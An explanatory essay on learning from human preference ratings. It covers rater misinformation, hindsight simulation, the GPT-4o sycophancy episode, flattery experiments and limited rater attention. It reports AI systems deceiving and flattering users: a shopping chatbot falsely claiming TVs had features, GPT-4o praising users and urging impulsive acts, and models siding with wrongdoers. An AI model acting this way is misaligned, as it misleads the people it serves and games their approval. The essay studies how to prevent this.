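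Strictly, the first condition covers people who misremember or misread information they have, not people who never had it. But Bernheim defers to indirect judgements only when they are correctly informed, so a rater who could not check an answer has no special claim to deference either.

An analyst can test for misunderstanding by asking Norma what is in the boxes before she chooses. Regret afterwards is weaker evidence, because if she opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had picked the red one, she may just have changed her mind. But if she says she thought the yellow box held bananas, she has identified the mistake.

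If people choose differently when they see more information, that also does not prove they lacked the facts before. Bernheim discusses a study by Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft in which shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax. The study treated purchases made without the tax on the tag as mistaken. But its own survey found that shoppers already knew about the tax, so the tags may have drawn their attention to it rather than informed them of it. For example, shoppers may have disliked being reminded that some of the money would go to the government.

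### A test with compound interest

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, used these ideas to test whether financial education improves people's decisions. They described the same investment in two ways and asked people how much they would pay for it each time. In an example from Bernheim's earlier account of the project, the complex description is $10 invested for 15 days at 6% a day, compounded daily, and the simple one is $24 in 15 days, which is the same amount apart from rounding.

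Suppose Norman will pay up to 75 cents now for each dollar he expects to receive in 15 days. He will pay up to $18 for the simple version, which returns $24. The complex version also returns $24, but if he ignores compounding, he expects it to earn 60 cents a day and return $19, so he will offer at most $14.25. At a price of $15, he would turn it down and miss a gain of $3.

Write r_s for the most he will pay for the simple version and r_c for the most he will pay for the complex one. Ambuehl and colleagues prove that, approximately:

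largest possible loss = |r_c − r_s|

expected loss = (η/2) · (r_c − r_s)²

Here η is the probability density of prices near r_s. Norman can lose at most $3.75. If every price from $0 to $24 is equally likely, η is 1/24 and his expected loss is about 29 cents. The formulas also cover people who overestimate compounding and pay too much.

Participants watched a video lesson taken from a popular investment guide, then valued the investments, then took a test on compound interest. One version of the lesson included practice questions with automated feedback, and another didn't. Both raised test scores and the prices people would pay for the complex investments. Since people usually underestimate compounding, both lessons seemed to work.

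Only the lesson with practice and feedback reduced the average gap between the two prices. The other lesson raised people's valuations whether or not they had been too low, so some people who had undervalued the investments now overvalued them, and those who had already overvalued them did so even more.

Two further versions of the lesson showed that people had learned from the explanation but changed their valuations because of the rhetoric. One version kept the rhetoric, including a remark attributed to Einstein that compound interest is the most powerful force in the universe, but left out most of the explanation. It raised valuations about as much as the full lesson but hardly affected test scores. The other kept the explanation without the rhetoric, and it raised test scores about as much as the full lesson but had little effect on valuations.

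The simple version also helps detect persuasion, because people can value it without understanding compounding. If a lesson makes people pay more for $24 in 15 days, it must have done something besides explain interest. Suppose the lesson makes Norman more patient, so that he will pay $21 for the simple version, but he still ignores compounding. He now offers about $16.63 for the complex version, and the gap grows from $3.75 to about $4.38 although his understanding of compounding hasn't changed. Ambuehl and colleagues correct for this by dividing the gap by what he will pay for the simple version, which gives 21% both before and after the lesson.

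### Testing raters with and without the facts

A developer could adapt this method by showing the same two answers with and without the relevant facts:

1. Select pairs where a factual mistake could change which answer is better. Include some where the confident answer is right.
2. Randomly assign raters to see either the answers alone or the answers with relevant facts and their sources.
3. After they choose, ask both groups a factual question about what following each answer would lead to.
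4. Use the informed group's choices if the other group misunderstood the facts, the informed group understood them, and the two groups chose differently.

The question should come after the choice because asking it first might affect what raters pay attention to. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, raters who had first checked for a list of errors gave those errors more weight in their overall scores.

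Suppose a parent asks whether honey is safe for a ten-month-old with a cough. One answer confidently recommends a spoonful, while the other hesitantly advises against it because honey can cause botulism in babies under one. In an invented result, 70% of raters who see only the answers pick the confident one, and most of them say afterwards that honey is safe at that age. Among raters who also see official health guidance, 10% pick it, and nearly all know the danger. The confident answer's reward relative to the other is 0.85 based on the first group's choices and −2.2 based on the second's. The developer has good reason to use the second figure, because parents want to avoid giving their children food that could poison them.

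If the first group had already known about botulism, their choices would need another explanation. They might have thought the hesitant answer was too unclear to help a worried parent, or overlooked the warning. The guidance might also have changed the second group's choices by alarming them, much as the tax on the price tag may have affected shoppers.

To check for persuasion, the developer can give a third group no facts about honey, only a general warning that AI answers are sometimes dangerously wrong. If this group moves towards the hesitant answer as much as the informed group does, the facts may not be what changed the informed group's choices. The pairs with a correct confident answer show whether raters have started to distrust confidence in general.

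In the financial experiment, participants valued two versions of the same investment without being told they were the same. This is hard to copy with raters, who would recognize a repeated pair of answers. Giving the information to one group of raters and not to another avoids the repetition, but it shows only the overall change. If half the raters would switch from A to B and the other half from B to A, the win rate would stay at 50% and the information would seem to have no effect.

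### Supplying evidence or expert judgement

Raters can only use facts that someone has found for them or that they have time to look up. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how an AI fact-checker could help. Google DeepMind asked online raters to judge whether sentences written by its Gemini models were accurate. The fact-checker searched the web, quoted sources, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers varied how much of this output the raters saw.

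On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, raters working without it were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the search results and quotations raised this to 73.3%, and these raters did no worse when the fact-checker's verdict, which they could not see, was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdict gave no clear improvement overall. It helped raters when the verdict was right, but made them less accurate than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong.

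*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar problem when people check AI answers against documents. Retrieved passages and AI explanations both saved time, but people who saw explanations relied more on the AI's answers and missed more of its mistakes. For complicated questions, sending people to the full document may work better.

A developer should therefore show raters sources and quotations, but not the verdict. If raters copy a verdict, their labels mostly repeat the fact-checker's opinion, including its mistakes. When the fact-checker is reliable, it may be simpler to use its verdict without asking a rater. Jain and colleagues got their best results by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and sending the remaining sentences to several raters, who saw the evidence and decided by majority. This method was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for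 the AI alone.

Raters may also need different help over time. In a later round, after the rater pool had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI judges' preferences sometimes depended on superficial features, such as the year of a citation. It recommends letting AI judges open the cited documents, as human raters can.

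Another option is to hire raters who already know the subject. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had experts and laypeople rate AI replies to people seeking emotional support. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between two experts was 0.80 on how well replies soothed the person, 0.69 on how well they reframed the problem and 0.40 on a third quality called "Endorse". Agreement among laypeople was only 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08, on a somewhat different measure. Averaging the lay ratings helped, and these averages agreed with the expert averages at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41.

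Experts can agree with each other and still be wrong, and they can disagree without making an error. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that their disagreement can reflect real differences in how they interpret a subjective task. A therapist may know better than a layperson whether constant reassurance makes anxiety worse, but that expertise doesn't settle whether someone who has had a terrible day wants advice or comfort. Expert labels are more useful for judging what an answer will do than for deciding what the user should want.

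### Judging advice after its consequences

Sometimes nobody knows whether advice was good until someone has followed it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a model simulates what happens after the user follows the advice and the rater sees the result before judging the conversation.

In the main experiment, a shopping chatbot helped customers choose between products whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger language model played both the customers and the raters during training. The researchers measured how well each customer did as follows:

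- A purchase without the required feature scored −1.
- Buying nothing scored 0.
- A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

One chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation learned to please customers while misleading them. Its average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average outcome was −0.71. In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot trained this way falsely said that two of the products had it. Training on ratings given in hindsight instead lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised the average outcome to 0.18.

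The researchers then tested two trained chatbots, each on 100 people. Participants shopped with an assigned requirement, rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the facts (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the facts (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
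| Outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same first ratings, although one left its customers much worse off. The second ratings clearly reflect this difference. This is strong evidence that people can rate advice highly because they misunderstand its consequences. The case was unusually clear, though, because the researchers had told participants what to look for. With real purchases, people may also disagree about whether the result was good.

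Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to separating the rater's judgement from the chatbot's promises. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic, but it can't influence a simulator that never sees the conversation. They argue that this removes the incentive to deceive even if the simulator is inaccurate. When the chatbot's own smaller model ran the simulation, the average outcome was still positive, at 0.12.

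An inaccurate simulator can still lead raters to prefer bad advice, because the advice affects what the user does. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that a herbal supplement cures insomnia. Simulated users who follow advice to take it will sleep well, so raters will prefer that advice. The raters would even pass a comprehension test based on the simulated facts. If the chatbot and the simulator come from the same model, they are likely to share such mistakes. A developer should therefore compare a sample of simulations with real outcomes and avoid using simulated hindsight on subjects where the two don't match.

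Luck can also mislead raters who judge options by their outcomes. Suppose one investment gains $100 nine times in ten and loses $5,000 otherwise, while a savings account gains nothing. The investment loses $410 on average, but raters who see one simulated outcome of each will prefer it 90% of the time. They need to see the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. Regret, in turn, can make a reasonable choice look like a mistake. A traveler who bought insurance and had no accident may regret the expense despite having understood the choice when making it.

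The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that, when the simulator is correct, stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most:

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. Ten steps may be too few, since 3.1 is large when the total reward can't exceed 10. A shopping simulation can end when the customer opens the box, but a simulation of advice about choosing a degree might have to cover years.

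### Choosing the facts

Whoever writes a fact sheet for raters can influence their choices even if every fact in it is accurate. Suppose two answers disagree about whether someone with knee pain should have surgery. Raters who read about pain relief after the operation may prefer the answer that recommends it, while raters who read about complications and recovery time may prefer the other.

The developer could ask one expert who supports surgery and one who opposes it to choose the facts, and give each side equal space. Testing several reasonable fact sheets would also help. If raters prefer the same answer whichever sheet they read, the choice of sheet matters little. If their preference changes although they understand the facts each time, the developer has no factual reason to trust one sheet over another. Bernheim's framework allows informed choices to conflict, and the two answers can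 stay unranked when they do.

The facts should also be relevant to the user's aim. If someone asks for the cheapest phone that can run a particular app, the relevant facts are the phones' prices and whether they can run the app. Facts about factory conditions might also change a rater's choice, but using that choice would replace the user's aim with the rater's.

Correcting a misunderstanding can make a decision worse if the misunderstanding was offsetting another problem. Ambuehl and colleagues mention people who eat too much but also overestimate the calories in food. Accurate calorie labels could lead them to eat even more. Ambuehl and colleagues recommend correcting each problem separately and relying on others to correct the rest. That makes sense as a long-term plan, but a developer who trains a model before the other problems are fixed may still get worse results from the preference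 labels of better-informed raters.

Replacing uninformed labels is most clearly justified in cases like the honey question, where almost everyone shares the goal and a reliable source settles the facts. Running the full test on every pair in a large dataset would be too expensive, but a developer could run it on samples from subjects where mistakes do the most harm, such as medicine and personal finance. Where the facts often change raters' choices, the developer could collect new labels from raters who are shown the sources.

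## Approval now and judgement later: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or praises them whether or not they deserve it. Users who tried the new version before its release had liked it. Unlike hired raters, they were judging answers to their own questions, but their approval still misled the company.

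### What changed and what the tests showed

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the thumbs data probably increased the shift toward flattery.

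Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 10%, the frank answer leads by 0.7 points. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, even though both signals give the same scores as before.

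OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which no test in the release process measured. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the users' approval and released the update.

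OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. On Sunday it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides complimenting users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In a fuller account three days later, it promised to change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and letting problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

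Neither account reports an experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, so the incident doesn't prove that the signal caused the flattery. The A/B test matters more here because users' immediate approval failed to reveal a problem that OpenAI's staff recognized within days of the release.

### Experiments on flattering AI

Flattery is common in other models too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

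Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. One experiment also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

In the last experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint with the same title).

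| Effect of flattery, in points | Imagined dispute, warmth varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

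Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7, except for trust, which they rated from 0 to 7. The measure of willingness to repair combines apologizing, acting to make things better and changing one's own behavior. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Participants gave lower ratings to replies they thought an AI had written, but those replies influenced them just as much.

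A reward model trained on these quality ratings would favor the flattering replies. It is less clear whether flattery made the participants worse off. Nobody had shown that the people in the live chat were wrong about their conflicts, so their greater confidence may sometimes have been justified. An apology also benefits the person who receives it, so a drop in willingness to apologize isn't necessarily a loss to the user.

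The experiments also compared flattery with criticism, so some of the effect may have come from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral AI. It was a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those assigned to an AI had twelve conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because uncritical agreement could be harmful.

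Participants with the flattering AI felt more understood than those with the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one.

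Ibrahim and colleagues also tested 1,099 people after a single conversation about a conflict. People who talked to a flattering AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who talked to a neutral one. This suggests that criticism accounts for part of what Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams measured different things.

### Choices that change as the moment approaches

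Economists have a standard model of people who plan to do one thing and then do another. In the quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta model, which David Laibson popularized in 1997, a person values a series of outcomes like this:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the benefit now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the benefits in later periods. The factor δ discounts the future at a steady rate, which never causes a change of plan. If the factor β is below 1, it discounts all later benefits by the same extra proportion, which can cause a change of plan.

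Suppose a woman wants comments on her business plan. A flattering review would give her 6 units of pleasure as she reads it. A frank review would give her no pleasure but would save her from an error, and avoiding that error would be worth 10 units to her a month later. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1.

| When she chooses | Value of flattering review | Value of frank review | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
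| The day before | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Frank |
| On the spot | 6 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Flattering |

The day before, both benefits lie in the future, so β reduces them equally. On the spot, β reduces only the benefit of the frank review, which still lies in the future.

Many economists judge welfare in this model by the long-run criterion, which sets β to 1. The frank review is then better, by 10 to 6. This criterion agrees with the more patient choice the person made the day before, and it treats the extra weight they later give to the present as an error.

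As with the salad and the burger, Bernheim and Rangel hold that we can't tell from the choices alone which self is right. The later self would be right if the pleasure of praise were worth 12 to the woman but she imagined only half of it when choosing in advance. The day before, she would compare 6 with 10 and pick the frank review. On the spot, she would compare 12 with 10 and pick the flattering one. Her choices would be the same as before, but the advance choice would now be the mistake.

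People sometimes restrict their own later choices, for example by putting savings in an account they can't touch. Defenders of the long-run criterion can cite this, but opening such an account is also a choice made in advance. It confirms that people want to control what they do later without showing that their earlier judgement is better.

If an analyst trusts the woman's choices at both moments, P* leaves the two reviews unranked, because she picks each of them once. It would rank the frank review higher if the error were worth more than 12 units, because she would then choose it even on the spot. It would rank the flattering review higher if the error were worth less than 6. Her choices therefore conflict only when the error is worth between 6 and 12 units, and serious errors in a business plan may well be worth more.

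A thumbs-up fits the model only loosely. It may just reflect how the woman felt when she read the review. She isn't giving up a future benefit for a present one, because she already has the review and gives up nothing by pressing the button.

### What people choose and what they feel

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, suggest judging outcomes by how they feel. They distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is while it lasts. An analyst who measures experienced utility doesn't have to decide whether to trust the woman's earlier choice or her later one. The woman could rate how she feels at regular intervals, and the analyst would add up the ratings.

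Asking her afterwards how it went is a poor substitute. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, but 69% chose to repeat the longer one. People tend to remember an episode by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted.

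By this standard, the evidence against flattery is fairly weak. Participants in the three-week trial felt better after flattering conversations, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being between the three styles. The lower satisfaction with social life is evidence against flattery, but the effect was small, and participants were judging their relationships rather than reporting their feelings. Someone who thinks welfare consists of pleasant experience would need longer studies before concluding that flattery is harmful, but someone who thinks it matters whether praise is true can object without waiting for them.

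### The same problem in recommender systems

Recommender systems, which select the posts and videos people see, had this problem before chatbots did. Platforms learn what users want largely from their engagement, such as clicks and time spent. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare but which can observe only their engagement. Each user has an impulsive system, which may keep them scrolling, and a deliberate system, whose values determine what is good for them.

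In a simplified version, the first post is worth 3 units to a user, later posts are worth nothing, and reading each post takes time worth 1 unit. A user without impulses reads one post and gains 2. Suppose the platform makes its posts harder to leave, so that after each one there is a 50% chance the user will impulsively read the next. The user then reads two posts on average and gains only 1. At 75%, the user reads four posts on average and loses 1. A user who foresees this loss will stop opening the app, so engagement can rise for a while and then suddenly fall to zero.

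The platform could also have improved the second post until it too was worth 3. A user without impulses would then read two posts and gain 4. The average number of posts is the same as in the case where the user gained 1, so the platform can't tell from engagement alone which change it has made. OpenAI faced a similar problem when it looked at usage patterns in its A/B test.

Researchers often justify recommender systems by saying that the systems estimate users' preferences and find items that satisfy them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue, more basically, that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that decades of behavioral science and philosophy have undermined.

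The criticism applies equally to a developer who treats thumbs-up data as a record of what is good for users. Kleinberg and colleagues do better because they specify in their model which preferences count. But they assume that the deliberate system is the right judge, and choices can't establish either that assumption or the long-run criterion.

### Why people might like flattery

A developer who wants to discount users' approval of flattery has to explain what is wrong with that approval. Users may falsely believe the praise is accurate, lack self-control, or enjoy being flattered while knowing that it is flattery.

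The developer has the best reason to intervene when the user holds a false belief. If the woman enjoys the praise because she thinks it is a fair assessment of her plan, her approval rests on a characterization failure. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the flattering AI as objective, fair or honest, and did so about as often as people who had talked to the critical one, according to the preprint. Flattery also had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

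A developer could test for this mistake by showing the woman that the model praises a much worse plan just as warmly, then asking her to rate the review she received again. If her rating drops, the developer can use the second rating instead of the first, as they would for anyone who lacked the facts when first rating a response.

False belief probably explains only part of the preference for flattery. In the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who picked the flattering AI tended to say that it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave objective advice. Many people therefore seem to have chosen flattery for reasons other than accuracy. However, the feeling of being understood can also be mistaken, because an AI that agrees with everyone may not have understood the particular person using it.

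The self-control explanation requires evidence that people want something different in advance. Ibrahim and colleagues asked another group how much they would value different kinds of support when discussing a personal problem. People wanted much less emotional support and reassurance from an AI than from someone close to them, but valued practical advice about equally from both. The apparent conflict with the flattering AI's later popularity may not be real, because different people answered the two questions, and rating a kind of support as less important isn't the same as choosing to go without it.

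Better evidence would come from users who tell ChatGPT in their settings to be blunt and then give a thumbs-up to responses that praise them. The developer could reasonably follow the standing instruction rather than the rating, provided the user can change the instruction. This would not justify making ChatGPT blunt with users who never asked for it.

Other users know they are being flattered. A man who has just lost his job may want an hour of reassurance and plan to think about his mistakes next week, so his approval doesn't need to be corrected for his sake. A developer may still limit flattery for other reasons, such as honesty or fairness to a friend who deserves an apology, but it should give those reasons rather than claim to know what the man really wants.

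The same thumbs-up could come from any of these users, so a general penalty for agreement would be too crude. It would also penalize accurate praise of a good plan. A more precise correction would penalize praise that doesn't vary with the quality of the work, which a developer can measure by submitting good and bad plans and comparing the replies. This is easy to defend when users ask for an assessment, because one that is always favorable doesn't give them what they asked for.

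### Asking again later

OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction implies judging answers, or whole models, after a delay. Delay clearly helped in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, where customers lowered their ratings of a misleading chatbot once they learned what they had bought. With flattery, people often make no such discovery. Someone who follows an AI's advice not to apologize may lose touch with a friend without connecting the two.

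*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 real interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. An AI classifier identified conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and users gave these a thumbs up more often than average.

Approval was well below average, however, where the transcript indicated that a user had already acted against their own values. Some users, for example, had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Approval stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs. This contrast is partly a result of the method, because the classifier relied on signs of regret to identify the harmful actions. It still shows the limits of waiting for a later judgement, since people who find out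 that something went wrong may change their minds, but someone who still believes a conspiracy theory after a month will probably still approve of the conversation that encouraged it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard Anthropic reward model on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into such behavior. Picking the highest-reward answer from up to 32 candidates didn't substantially change the share of harmful answers. A reward model trained for several aims at once therefore doesn't have to reproduce the bias in users' thumbs ratings, although this one didn't correct it either.

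Delayed ratings have practical problems too. People who disliked the model may have stopped using it and won't answer the survey. Those who do answer rely on memory, which is subject to the distortions that Kahneman and colleagues describe. A user who has had 200 conversations in a month can't say which of them made the month better or worse.

Developers can avoid the last problem by randomly assigning users to different versions of a model and comparing how those users are doing later, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. In their trial, the effect on social satisfaction was a fifth of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of that size reliably takes about 400 people per version, which is easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Such a trial can show that one version is worse than another, but it doesn't supply a reward for each answer.

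A delayed rating is also a judgement from a particular moment, so a developer needs a reason to prefer it. The developer could look for one by randomly dividing users who received a flattering review into three groups. The first would rate the review immediately, the second a week later, and the third a week later after reading an independent assessment of their work. If ratings fall only in the third group, the original approval probably rested on a false belief. If they also fall in the second group, which received no new information, users may have regained perspective or may just have forgotten how pleasant the praise was, so the developer has less reason to overrule their original approval.

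### What users would endorse on reflection

AI companies also appeal to judgements that users haven't made but would make if they thought about it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells Claude to avoid flattery and not to encourage excessive reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. It defines acceptable forms of reliance as those "a person would endorse on reflection". It also asks Claude to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests", without being paternalistic.

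This standard has the same weakness as other forms of preference purification: the result may depend on when a person reflects. The woman might endorse frankness the day before her review and kindness the day after a painful one. A company that guesses what she would endorse could easily substitute its own view of how she should live for hers.

In Anthropic's own, more modest example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but if they have said that they want to improve their skills, the model can rely on that statement. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes guidance that users have authorized to help them pursue their own higher-order goals from goals that someone else sets for them.

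A model can also fail to follow a written standard. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users in these areas seldom see an outcome that would show them the praise was unearned, so later ratings are unlikely to correct the problem.

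Developers could make the reflective standard easier to check by asking users what they want before the conversation starts. A user sharing a short story could choose between encouragement and criticism, and raters could then judge the answer against that request. The earlier choice shouldn't automatically override a later one, so the user should be free to switch. If users ask for criticism and then switch to encouragement after the first harsh paragraph, the developer will at least have a record of both choices, which a thumbs-up at the end doesn't provide.

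## Important differences that raters do not notice

Two answers can differ in an important way and still look alike to most raters. Suppose a user asks for code to store customers' passwords. Both answers run, but one stores the passwords in a form that a thief could read. The flaw is visible on the screen, but most raters skim the code and pick more or less at random. A standard reward model trained on these choices will give the two answers about the same score.

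### A formula for limited attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, works out what comparisons can reveal when raters have limited attention. In Xing's model, a label depends on the true difference between two answers, the attention that raters pay to it, and a default:

log-odds that A beats B = η + β · Δ

Here Δ is how much better raters would judge A to be than B if they took in everything relevant to the developer's intended standard. β is attention, which can be zero but not negative. η is the default, a tendency to choose one answer that doesn't depend on its quality, such as a tendency caused by its position on the screen. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model is the special case with no default and the same attention for every pair.

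If there is no default, a true difference of 2 with attention of 0.1 gives log-odds of 0.2, and so does a true difference of 0.2 with attention of 1. Raters pick the better answer 55% of the time in both cases. Xing calls a pair "hard because close" if the answers are similar in value, and "hard because hidden" if they differ a lot but the difference takes effort to see.

A reward model fitted to these labels scores the answers 0.2 apart in both cases. That gap is accurate for the close pair, where a wrong pick does little harm. For the hidden pair, the gap is a tenth of the true difference, and 45% of the labels favor a much worse answer.

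Collecting more labels can reveal the better answer in a hidden pair, but a majority vote would need about 270 labels to identify it 95% of the time. If raters were fully attentive (β = 1), each would pick the better answer 88% of the time, and three labels would be enough. Xing proves that no method can avoid the need for many labels when β · Δ is small. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/(β · Δ)², and if attention is zero, no number is enough.

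When raters split evenly on a pair because nobody looked closely, another label adds almost no information about the reward difference. This weakens the common rule of labelling the pairs on which raters split most evenly, which relies on the Bradley–Terry model, where labels on those pairs are the most informative.

The formula draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of learning more about their options against the effort it takes. The theory treats attention as one divided by the effort needed to get information, so raters look less closely where checking is harder. The formula follows exactly from the theory only under special conditions, and Xing uses it as an approximation.

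### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can also put answers in the wrong order. Xing proves that Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce a set of win rates if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. For three answers, this means that the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C equal those of A beating C.

The labels pass this test if attention is the same for all pairs and there is no default, because attention then only scales all the rewards by the same factor. They also pass if the default is a fixed bonus for a feature such as length, because the fitted reward then includes that bonus. They usually fail if attention differs from pair to pair.

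Suppose the true rewards of three answers are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B and C have the same layout, so raters comparing them easily notice C's mistake. A takes a different approach, so it is harder to compare with either.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Raters who pick the better answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
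| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

For each pair, most raters are right, and the majority preferences contain no cycle. But the log-odds of A beating C do not equal the sum of the log-odds of A beating B and B beating C, which would require A to beat C 92% of the time. If each pair is equally common in the data, the best-fitting rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B above A.

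B gets a higher score than A because fitting matches each answer's total number of predicted wins to its actual total. With 100 labels per pair, A wins 60 times against B and 60 times against C, for a total of 120. B wins 40 times against A and 88 times against C, for a total of 128. B's total is higher because its advantage over C is easy to see.

Xing's general version of the example has log-odds of ε, ε and 5ε. With C's reward set to zero and ε small, matching the totals gives two equations for the rewards a and b:

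2a − b = 2ε

2b − a = 4ε

The solution is a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3, so B again ranks above A.

More labels in the same proportions would only make the developer more confident in this ranking. Dropping the comparisons between B and C would put A back on top but leave B and C tied.

### What comparisons cannot separate

In this example, the developer could get the right order by following the majorities instead of the fitted rewards. That works only if there is no default. Once defaults are possible, Xing proves that any set of rewards can explain any set of win rates. A 55% win rate for A, for instance, has at least these explanations:

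| Explanation | True difference | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but few raters notice | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B is much better, but few notice and raters lean towards A | −2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The log-odds are 0.2 in every row. A developer who can rule out defaults knows that A is better, but still can't tell by how much. A bigger reward model would not resolve this ambiguity. A Bayesian prior would favor one explanation, but only because the developer had already assumed it was more likely.

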